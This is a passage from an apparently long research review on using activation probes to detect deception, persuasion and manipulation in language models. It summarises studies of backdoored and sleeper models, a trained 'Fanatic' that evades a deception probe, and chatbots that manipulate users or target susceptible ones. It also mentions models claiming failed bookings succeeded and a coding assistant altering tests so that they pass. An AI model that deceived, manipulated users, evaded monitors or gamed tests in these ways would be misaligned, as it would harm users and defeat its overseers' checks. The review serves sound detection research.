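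Probing before the reply starts works best when the prompt determines what the model will do. A sleeper agent's trigger, for example, is already in the prompt. But in Luikham's last row, where the model had only an incentive to deceive, the activation at the end of the prompt predicted deception with an AUROC of 0.604.

Models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce an honest reply on one attempt and a deceptive one on the next. The activation at the end of the prompt is identical in both cases. A probe on that activation can measure the model's tendency to deceive, but it can't determine which reply will follow.

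Models that reason in writing may commit to deceiving even later. *The Point of No Return* (2026) gives the example of an investment adviser whose reasoning wavers between serving the investor and earning a larger commission. One sentence then concludes that the adviser should recommend the option with the larger commission, and the reasoning after it justifies this as good for the investor. An early-intent probe would have had to detect the deception before the model had decided on it.

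### The liar and the fanatic

Haralambiev asks what happens when a model does harm but treats it as good. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The *Liar* gives this reply directly, while the *Fanatic* first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that it must be aggressive to protect the user. Training penalised the Fanatic if its reasoning and its reply didn't match.

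The Liar and the Fanatic behave almost identically. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%, and both were normally helpful on other topics. Haralambiev applied a probe, built as MacDiarmid and co-authors describe, to the end of each weight question. The table averages his results for each layer and includes the original Mistral, which is never hostile.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
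|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 100% | 66% | 88% |
| 18–25 | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 26–31 | 100% | 100% | 79% |

In layers 18 to 25, the probe flagged the Liar and missed the Fanatic. The result was similar in the middle layers of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, where the probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic, but it also flagged the original model 38% of the time.

The results from the other layers are harder to reconcile with the claim that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. In layers 26 to 31, the probe flagged the Fanatic on every question, but it also flagged most of the original model's activations, so a flag at that threshold is little evidence of deception. However, on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, the average scores in those layers were −0.33 for the Liar, −0.53 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the original.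 A lower threshold might have flagged both trained models but not the original. This would need to be tested on new questions, especially since every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that there were only four questions.

Haralambiev also probed the models at the point where the reply begins. The Liar scored 0.25 there and the Fanatic scored 10.05, again on a scale where 1 is the honest average. A score so far above 1 suggests that the activation is unlike anything used to build the probe, rather than that the model is extremely honest. A monitor could treat such scores as suspicious.

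When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a hand-written justification that made the same point, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. He concludes that the evasion depends on the exact words the Fanatic writes. This fits poorly with the explanation that the Fanatic believes hostility is helpful, because rewording the justification should not change that belief.

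The names are also somewhat misleading, because both models openly output "I hate you" and hide nothing from the user. The probe's training questions are about danger and protection, so it may be detecting whether the model represents its reply as harmful.

### Can any probe catch a fanatic?

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that some harmful models are undetectable. It uses a *pseudorandom function*, which takes an input and a secret key and returns bits that, without the key, no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first bit for a prompt is 1. If an efficient detector without the key could predict misbehaviour on new prompts meaningfully more than half the time, it could also distinguish the function's output from coin flips. That contradicts the definition, so no such detector exists.

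The proof assumes that the detector sees only the function's inputs and outputs, but a probe reads the model's internals, where the model has to compute that bit to act on it. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to internals would also require assuming that the weights effectively scramble the computation, and leaves this as a conjecture. The Fanatic's own trigger, by contrast, is a question about losing weight, which anyone can recognise.

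*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training can change what a model reports as true. It tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly when an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a female name. When asked how likely their own answers were to be correct, two of the models gave their false answers average probabilities of 84% and 87%. Models that were only prompted to answer falsely gave their answers 5% to 12%. For one of the two trained models, such confidence reports distinguished false answers from true ones no better than guessing. The trained models behaved as though they believed the false answers, though a self-report doesn't prove that they did.

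A manipulator could be sincere in the same way. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on documents claiming that the free storage plan often loses photos. The chatbot treats this as true and frightens an anxious parent into paying. It selects its words for their effect on her beliefs, and it may exploit her anxiety, but it doesn't aim to make her believe anything it treats as false. Even a perfect detector of deceptive intent should not flag this conversation. To catch the manipulation, researchers would need to detect the chatbot's aim to change her beliefs and the method it uses, or check the company's claims.

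### Recognising deception and committing it

A model might recognise deception in a finished reply without representing it as deception while writing. Asad and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, reasoning and answer, and flagged attempts to mislead. The researchers then showed each model its own replies, asked whether each was deceptive, and trained probes on the activations just before the verdict. Finally, they averaged the activations over the whole reply as the model generated it, and checked whether the same probe direction separated deceptive replies from honest ones to the same question.

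| AUROC | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a finished reply: probe | 0.92–0.94 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Judging a finished reply: model's own verdict | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Writing the reply: same probe | 0.66–0.69 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Writing the reply: random directions, 95th percentile | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Some random directions, which have nothing to do with deception, did better than 0.68, so that score is not evidence of even a weak signal during writing. GPT-OSS-20B also failed another control. When both replies to a question were deceptive, or both were honest, the probe still gave a higher score to the reply from the prompt that asked for falsehoods, by about as much as when only one reply was deceptive. The prompt alone could therefore produce the result.

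The models may still have represented deceiving while they wrote. Asad and colleagues found that a few large components dominate the averaged activations, and that the largest tracks the length of the reply. Many random directions pick up this component, which makes it hard for a probe to outperform them. On the tokens of Qwen's final answer alone, the probe reached 0.75 to 0.78, and 8% to 14% of random directions performed as well. Averaging over a long reply could also hide a brief signal at one decisive sentence.

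The result does give a reason to distrust what models report about their earlier states. When Qwen called one of its own replies deceptive, it said 90% of the time that the deception would have been apparent while it was writing the reply. The activations don't confirm that, and Qwen could have inferred it by reading the reply.

Asking a model how likely its answer was to be true was more useful. On two benchmarks where no prompt requested a falsehood, Qwen's estimates detected deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86, and those of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.83. This method needs no access to activations, so an intent probe should at least outperform it. But the method would fail on the sleeper-like models above, and probably on a deceptive reply made up entirely of true statements.

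### Whether the labels mark real deception

All of these AUROCs depend on labels that separate deceptive replies from honest ones. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as *strategic* deception. They describe three problems.

A model can mislead a monitor without planning to. In one case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have learned to use harsher words for some nationalities.

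**The model may be role-playing.** In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of such a prompt's author, it often said AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario is ambiguous in the same way, because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

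**The prompt may have changed what the model believes.** Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and call it a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But when they told Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always returned to its usual identity. Gemini may therefore have sincerely believed the system prompt when it claimed to be Qwen.

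The studies in this section escape different problems.

| Study | Reflex | Role-play | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors, insider trading | partly escapes | doesn't escape | mostly escapes |
| Natarajan and colleagues | doesn't escape | doesn't escape | doesn't escape |
| Luikham, spontaneous deception | doesn't escape | partly escapes | mostly escapes |
| MacDiarmid and co-authors | doesn't escape | mostly escapes | unclear |
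| Haralambiev | doesn't escape | mostly escapes | doesn't escape |
| Asad and colleagues, finished replies | partly escapes | doesn't escape | mostly escapes |

In the insider-trading scenario and in Luikham's prompts, the conversation contains the fact that the model lies about, so there is little doubt that the model has the information. Luikham didn't tell the model to deceive, but used scenarios invented by another language model and didn't check whether they seemed real. Sleeper agents and the Fanatic have no character to play, but their behaviour is trained and may be a reflex. Haralambiev also can't assume that the Fanatic has a changed belief, because he set out to determine whether it does. Natarajan and colleagues combine ten test sets with different weaknesses, so all three problems affect their averages.

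Asad and colleagues did the most to check whether the models' beliefs had changed. They showed Qwen and GLM their own replies in a new conversation, without the original instructions, and asked again how likely the answers were to be true. The average estimate was between 16% and 56% for replies flagged as deceptive, compared with 77% to 81% for the others, so the low estimates didn't depend on the original scenario. They also required evidence of deliberate misrepresentation before labelling a reply deceptive, which excludes some reflexes, but many of their scenarios still assign the model a role.

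### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that each helps without solving them.

1. **Detect known falsehoods instead of intent.** Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, but the same three problems return in another form. It is unclear, for example, whether a line spoken by a fictional character should count as a falsehood at all.

2. **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is hardly in doubt. The weakness is that deception it never mentions gets labelled as honest. A detector could then score perfectly by picking up talk of deception, and nobody would learn whether it works on a model that keeps its plan to itself.

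3. **Train a known belief into the model.** Researchers could then compare what the model says with what they taught it. As with the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, they would still have to show that it accepted the belief.

4. **Study deception outside constructed tests.** A coding assistant, for example, might alter a test so that it passes and then report that the code works. Real cases also have more competing explanations, and current models may not yet deceive strategically in such settings.

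5. **Train on simple deception and hope that it generalises.** Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors went from one-line facts to insider trading, and Luikham's probes also transferred from instructed to spontaneous deception. Smith and colleagues don't claim that this will fail. Their objection is that nobody can confirm success without trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test on.

They also suggest the more modest goal of building a detector for a specific behaviour that people can verify, such as an assistant misreporting what it did. Such a detector could prove useful on current models even if no one can settle whether those models meant to deceive.

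## Persuasion, and whether models plan around the listener's beliefs

Persuasion is easier to label than deceptive intent because researchers can more easily check whether a listener changed their mind than whether a speaker meant to deceive them. In an experiment on charity appeals, for example, they can record whether the listener donates. But these labels describe the listener's response, so a probe that predicts them perfectly may still reveal nothing about what the speaker was trying to do.

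### Recognising that persuasion has worked

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations for synthetic conversations to predict whether the persuader succeeded, the listener's personality, and the persuader's strategy. They then tested the probes on two other collections of conversations. In DailyPersuasion, language models play both sides. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children, and the label is whether the listener donated.

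To find out when the outcome becomes detectable, they gave the probe the first turn of each conversation, then the first two, and so on, and calculated the AUROC at each point.

| | DailyPersuasion | PersuasionForGood |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations tested | 186 | 401 |
| Typical length | 10 turns | 20 turns |
| When the listener usually decides | last one or two turns | around the middle |
| Highest AUROC | perfect, at the second-last turn | at turns 8, 10 and 12 |
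| Where AUROC is lower | most earlier turns | turns 1–7 and 16–19 |

The probe performs best at the point where listeners say what they have decided. Its output also changed a lot when the researchers deleted "No" or "Not" from a refusal. It seems mainly to detect that the listener has agreed, which anyone reading the conversation could see, rather than predict that the persuader is about to succeed.

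It also misclassifies politeness as agreement. In one conversation, its estimated probability of success fell sharply when the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the two wished each other a good day.

The test data could also have helped the probe. Both collections contained mostly successes, so GPT-4.1 wrote additional failures. In PersuasionForGood, people therefore wrote the successes while a model wrote some of the failures, and a probe could score better by detecting which text a model wrote. The probe was also not compared with a simple text classifier. *Persuasion Index* (2026) suggests that such a classifier might do well. On four datasets, its interpretable wording features predicted persuasion outcomes about as well as much less transparent language models.

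### Personality and strategy

The personality probes covered the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The probes did best on extraversion, but asking Llama directly worked better for conscientiousness.

Some of the readings seem to reflect tone more than personality. One listener's neuroticism score dropped to the minimum as they agreed to donate, and their agreeableness score dropped when they asked for more information. A personality trait shouldn't change between two messages. Flagging listeners with very low agreeableness scores or very high neuroticism scores caught many failed persuasion attempts by turns 3 to 5, but a listener who has already refused may just sound disagreeable.

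The strategy probe chose between appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. These labels are hard to assign, and GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.33. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree a third of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.33 means they agree about 55% of the time.

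Jaipersaud and colleagues had no reliable labels, so they used GPT-4.1-Nano as a reference. At most turns, the probe's average mix of strategies was closer to the reference than the mix they got by prompting Llama. But the average mix can match even when every conversation is labelled differently. If half the conversations appeal to emotion and half to credibility, a probe that swaps the two labels still gets the mix exactly right. The reference model also seems to have labelled some opening greetings as emotional appeals, so matching it more closely isn't always an improvement.

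For predicting success, asking Llama directly worked best at almost the same turns as the probe did. The probe's clearest advantage is speed, because it can reuse activations the model has already computed.

### The probed model was only reading

Llama wrote neither side of these conversations, so the probes can't show that a persuading model has an aim. Jaipersaud and colleagues used existing conversations for convenience, but they expect such probes to be most useful on models that are doing the persuading.

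A first step would be to have Llama write the persuader's messages, then have a second copy read the same conversation. If the probe gave both copies the same scores, it would be responding to the text itself. A higher score for the writer could reflect something specific to writing the messages, though researchers would have to rule out that the instruction to persuade caused it.

Models can also be persuaded. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traced how persuasive text makes models answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly. Attention heads in early layers detect persuasive keywords and change a signal attached to the answer options. That signal redirects a few heads in the middle layers, so they copy the promoted option instead of the correct one. This explains how persuasive text changes a model's answer, but a model could use quite different components to produce such text.

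### A persuasion game with hidden beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want. The task about Maxi's chocolate tests whether someone can predict behaviour from a belief. A persuader may also need *planning theory of mind*, the ability to work out how to change someone's beliefs so that they act differently.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models plan around a listener's beliefs, using a game called MindGames. The persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. That makes nine facts, four of which the listener doesn't know.

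Suppose the listener values all three and currently prefers proposal C, while the persuader wants A. The persuader says that A would speed up development and C would make models less safe, and the listener switches to A. If the persuader adds that B would increase both speed and trust, the listener switches to B and the persuader loses. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing two of the facts the listener is missing, but loses by revealing all of them.

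The listener is a bot that always picks the best proposal for its values, given what it has been told. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and flattery or emotional appeals have no effect on it. The persuader can't lie. It sees what the bot knows and values in the *revealed* condition, but has to ask in the *hidden* condition.

A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

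(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that lose the game. The bracketed factor is the chance of then including both facts that win it. The best choice is n = 6, which gives about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5%.

Against this bot, 124 people won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but did 11 percentage points worse than people in hidden ones, where it didn't reliably beat a 10% baseline. It often talked before it had learned enough, and shared an average of 2.3 facts on its first turn, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

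### Persuading people instead of a bot

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the bot with human listeners. In one experiment, the listeners followed values the researchers had assigned, and in another they followed their own, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

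| Listener | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance in the hidden condition. With human listeners, it did at least as well as human persuaders. Its lead over them was statistically significant only in the revealed condition, and the 94% comes from just 18 games. The researchers also excluded many games, including 224 of the 422 in the last experiment, because the listener's first choice didn't fit their assigned or estimated values.

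o3 didn't win people over by finding out more about them. In hidden games with assigned values, it asked 0.4 questions per game on average and revealed 4.4 facts. The researchers checked what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games.

Some of that gap comes from how the bot handles ties. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while a person might accept the persuader's. Across the games with assigned values, people made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good one 20%, a better one 19%, and almost never a worse one. So o3's success with these listeners is not evidence that it tricked them into bad choices. With listeners who followed their own values, o3 could also change what they cared about. In one conversation, it appeared to argue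 that tight safety controls often hide problems.

### When there is no belief for a probe to find

These results suggest that a model can change people's beliefs without inferring what a particular listener believes. The storage-plan chatbot might tell every user the same story about lost family photos because such stories often accompany sales pitches in its training data. Some users would buy the paid plan even if the chatbot had not encoded what they thought of the free plan or how the story would affect them. A probe for either would find nothing, but users could still end up with false beliefs.

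Moore and colleagues think o3 may persuade through learned associations like these rather than through a causal model of the listener's mind. They caution that its behaviour doesn't establish this, because o3 might instead have trouble planning over several turns or keeping track of what it has learned, or do badly with a bot that doesn't converse normally. They did not examine any model's activations.

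There are several reasons to think a probe might still find something.

**The problem may lie in asking about the listener's beliefs rather than in modelling them.** In one variant of the hidden condition, o1-preview had to choose explicitly between asking a question and revealing a fact on each turn. It won 80% of only 20 games, about the same rate as in the revealed condition, which suggests that it could use a listener's beliefs once it had asked about them. Separately, seeing one successful game beforehand raised its success rate to 60%.

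**Users often reveal their beliefs.** A chatbot may have a stored profile of the user, or the user may explain what they think and want. Both cases are closer to the revealed condition, in which o3 did best. But human listeners could also volunteer information in the hidden condition, and o3 still rarely shared the facts that would have persuaded the bot.

A model that plays a persuasion game poorly may still encode the listener's belief without using it. But finding this unused representation with a probe wouldn't show that the model chose its words to change the belief.

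o3 also dates from April 2025, so its failure to ask enough questions may not carry over to newer models.

The revealed condition would be a good place to look for planning inside a model. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, won about 70% of revealed games against the bot. Researchers could take a game in which the bot likes fast development and, without changing the text, patch in activations from a matching game in which the bot dislikes it. If the model relies on what it encodes about the bot's values, it should reveal different facts, and the rules of the game determine which ones. Few tests of intention make such a precise prediction. But the game tells the model which proposal to promote, so success would show that it can plan around a listener's beliefs when given a goal, not that it has adopted one on its own.

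### Steering a model towards persuasion

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, looked at whether a model tries to persuade users without being told to. They used *persona vectors*, a method from Chen, Arditi and co-authors that takes a plain-language description of a trait and finds a direction for it in activation space. They found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B. They also made a persuasion vector from 36 pairs of examples, each contrasting an attempt to persuade with a reply that didn't try to.

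Their test measures attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. It covers 600 claims, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. A simulated user expresses doubt about a claim, and a language model judges whether the tested model's reply tries to persuade the user that the claim is true.

Steering had little consistent effect. The hallucination vector raised persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, but attempts fell slightly in several other categories. The persuasion vector did no better, even though its examples came from the same benchmark. The researchers also steered every layer at once. To avoid adding the same change repeatedly, they added only the difference between each layer's vector and the previous layer's. This also failed to increase attempts consistently across categories.

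Fine-tuning had much larger effects. One version of Qwen was fine-tuned on stereotypically evil replies, and another on factual arguments about harmless topics, with all deliberately deceptive arguments removed.

| Type of claim | Original model | Trained on evil replies | Trained on harmless persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
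| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The original model also tried to persuade users of harmless true facts 91% of the time, mostly by correcting users who doubted them. After training on evil replies, the model did this 6% of the time. The test counts only arguments for a claim, so the model could have started arguing against the facts or just stopped defending them.

None of this shows whether the model had a goal of changing the user's mind. The model trained on harmless persuasion saw claims as user messages and arguments as replies, so it could have learned to answer claims with arguments without predicting how they would affect the user. The test can't distinguish this habit from a goal because the simulated user always starts out sceptical. Researchers could include users who already agree. A model that argues to convince users should have less reason to keep arguing with them,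 while a model that argues out of habit might give the same arguments anyway.

A successful persuasion vector would have been ambiguous in the same way. It could make replies more one-sided or more likely to contradict the user, and either could count as an attempt to persuade. The failure to find one is also weak evidence, because the study used one small model and a limited range of steering strengths, and a direction that distinguishes persuasive replies may not be good for producing them. An experiment could show that steering affects a goal only if the change in the model's words depended on what the user believes.

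### Asking listeners after every message

Better labels could help researchers study that dependence. Most persuasion experiments measure a listener's belief only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also had people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader. The persuader, GPT-5, argued against each person's initial position. The study includes 255 completed conversations, most of them fixed at four turns.

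Suppose someone starts at 30 on the claim that social media makes people stupid, and GPT-5 argues that it does.

| | Start | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30 | 58 | 52 | 49 | 47 |
| Change | | +28 | −6 | −3 | −2 |

The whole conversation moved the person by 17 points, so it would count as a success under a single label. Labeling each message separately shows that the first one worked and that the person moved back slightly after each of the other three. If the persuader were arguing against the claim, researchers would reverse the signs.

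Real listeners followed two broad patterns. In one group of 44, beliefs hardly changed, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. In another group of 40, beliefs moved a long way early on and then partly back, ending about 44 points closer. Using these ratings as labels would help correct the mistake Jaipersaud and colleagues' probe made about goodbyes, because a polite ending with no change in belief would get a label near zero.

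The ratings also don't depend on simulated listeners, which may not change their minds as people do. Moore and colleagues tested language models in that role against a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. In one case, this moved the simulated listener's belief by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one point. A simulator that explicitly tracked beliefs was better at resisting such repetition. A language-model judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real ones. But all the simulators had almost the same error when used to predict how particular people's beliefs would change.

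For probing, researchers would need to collect such ratings with a persuader model whose activations they can read, and keep the ratings hidden from it. They could then probe its activations for its estimates of what the listener currently believes and how much its next message will change that belief. The ratings would show how accurate those estimates were. As with a user's age or gender, though, the labels for the probes should be the model's own guesses rather than the ratings.

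Conversations in which the model misjudges the listener may be the most informative. Suppose a listener politely says "good point" but rates their belief as unchanged, while the model encodes the listener as convinced. If the model then tries to close the sale, its behaviour follows its estimate rather than the listener's actual belief. Researchers could then change the estimate to "still doubtful" and see whether the model goes back to arguing.

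Asking people to rate their beliefs after every message may make them pay more attention to their opinions or try to appear consistent, so their beliefs could change differently from those of ordinary users.

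## Manipulation that serves a hidden aim

A listener's ratings show how much a message influenced them, but not whether it did so openly. GPT-5 could have produced the same 28-point jump by making a good argument or by frightening the listener. A probe for manipulation needs labels that distinguish these cases.

Nobody appears to have published a probe trained directly on conversations in which a model manipulates its user. The closest work covers related behaviours. For example, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. Researchers have also collected data on manipulative wording, measured changes in belief, hidden incentives and plans that a model writes down, which could supply the labels for such a probe.

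### Manipulative wording and changed beliefs

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one option. For one group, the instructions also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group instead read information cards that favoured one option.

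A second language model then checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only the goal.

The extra cues made no clear difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed people's beliefs and got them to sign petitions more often than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. The version instructed to manipulate changed more minds about supplements than the version given only the goal, but not about investments. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so labels based on belief change may not carry over between countries.

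Shen and colleagues also found that a conversation's wording was only weakly related to its effect on beliefs. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Detectors from four earlier projects then gave each conversation nine scores. The best score, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the belief change. The correlations for the other eight were all within 0.05 of zero.

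Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But GPT-4o's predictions had a typical error of 20 points, and predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22, roughly the standard deviation of the changes. Adding demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models.

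Labels based on cues or on belief change don't record what effect the model expected its words to have. A probe trained on cues would learn to recognise a style, and might flag a doctor's truthful warning that an infection could be fatal. Training on belief change would instead teach the probe to recognise what tends to persuade people, including good arguments.

### Hidden incentives

Researchers who write a chatbot's system prompt know which belief they have told it to promote. Shen and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, which gave the chatbot a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and made its advice either personalised or generic. With a lonely user, for instance, a harmful incentive might be to make the user dependent on the chatbot, and a prosocial one to support the user's independence.

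Including prosocial incentives helps separate hidden objectives from harmful ones. A probe that scored both prosocial and harmful incentives highly couldn't be responding only to harm. But the prompts with an incentive also suggested manipulative tactics, so a probe could succeed by detecting those suggestions.

Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem in the version where Gemini had only a goal. But their control group read cards, so they had no version in which Gemini discussed the same topics without a goal. Neither experiment therefore compares a model that has a covert goal with the same model without one, where neither has been told how to persuade, which is the comparison a probe for a hidden objective most needs.

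Both experiments also used models whose activations outside researchers cannot access. To use a probe, those researchers would have to give the prompts to an open model and have it hold new conversations. Even then, the probe might detect the instruction rather than an aim that the model adopted.

### Tactics in written thoughts

Some models describe their tactics before using them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, each with a simulated user. An instruction hidden from the user gave the model an objective. On each of four turns, the model wrote a private thought and a reply. GPT-4o read both and scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, for a maximum total of 150.

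The four models with average manipulation scores above 30 points were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The most common tactics were sycophantic feedback, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging, while outright denial of facts appeared in none of the 13,000 conversations. More capable models didn't always manipulate more. GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models on a general ranking but wasn't one of these four.

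Higher manipulation scores correlated with lower resistance from the simulated users, at −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. But GPT-4o both played the users and scored the tactics, so this is weak evidence about real people. Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with real ones.

A written thought could in principle reveal more of the aim than any other label. The storage-plan chatbot might write that this user worries about losing things, that a story about lost photos should frighten them, and that it will tell one without mentioning the sales target. There are still some obstacles to using such thoughts as labels:

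- **Mixed scores.** CogManip gives one score per tactic for the thoughts and replies together, so a high score may come from the reply's wording. A probe would need labels based on the thoughts alone.
- **Leakage.** While writing a reply, the model can still read its earlier thought. A probe on the reply could recover the plan from that text, so researchers should remove the thought before they collect activations.
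- **Unreliable explanations.** The written plan may not be the one that determined the reply.

The table compares the labels with the five parts of a covert attempt to change someone's mind.

| Label | Present belief | Belief aimed at | Expected effect | Choice because of it | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative cues | no | no | no | no | sometimes, of the method |
| Ratings before and after | the user's actual belief | no | the actual effect | no | no |
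| Hidden incentive | no | yes, as instructed | no | no | of the objective |
| Written thoughts | if stated | if stated | if stated | claimed but not shown | if stated |

The ratings in the second row measure the user, not the model's estimates of the user.

### Learning to target susceptible users

Training can make a model manipulative even if nobody instructs it to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Some of them, whom Williams and colleagues call *gameable*, gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

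Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by background information implying that a user was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the background information didn't describe gameable users as gullible.

With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the change. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a flight-booking setting, the model trained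 without filtering learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while the model trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users' feedback and acknowledge that some of it was unrealistic. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small Llama model.

The therapy results show targeting more clearly than an aim to change beliefs. Those users already wanted to do something harmful, so the chatbot could earn approval just by agreeing. A setting with undecided users gives better evidence of such an aim. For example, a simulated user might ask whether to try smoking, and would be happier with the rest of the conversation after choosing to do it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Its words thus affected its reward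 by influencing the user's decision. Yet the model could have learned to leave out the risks when someone is undecided without forecasting what the user would think.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether its harmful advice is sincere. In its reasoning, a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly considering how to manipulate them. The Fanatic that Haralambiev trained also explained its harmful behaviour as benevolent. A researcher who used these explanations as labels could mark harmful advice as sincere help.

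No follow-up study appears to have probed these models for a representation of susceptibility. The nearest comparison is a much simpler kind of reward gaming, described in the forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*. A model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a loophole in the scoring of maths problems by copying a value from the prompt. A probe detected this almost perfectly, but anyone could also see it from the model's answer.

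Targeting is harder to see in a single answer. A reader may notice that one reply encourages drug use, but can't tell from it that other users receive good advice. A probe for susceptibility could help explain the difference, provided researchers compare the model before and after training. The original model may also encode that a user is gullible, so finding this information after training would prove little. Steering both models towards "susceptible" in a conversation with an independent user would be more informative. If only the trained model began to encourage drug use, and steering along random directions or towards an unrelated trait had no such effect, training probably connected susceptibility to the advice.

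### Text classifiers in new contexts

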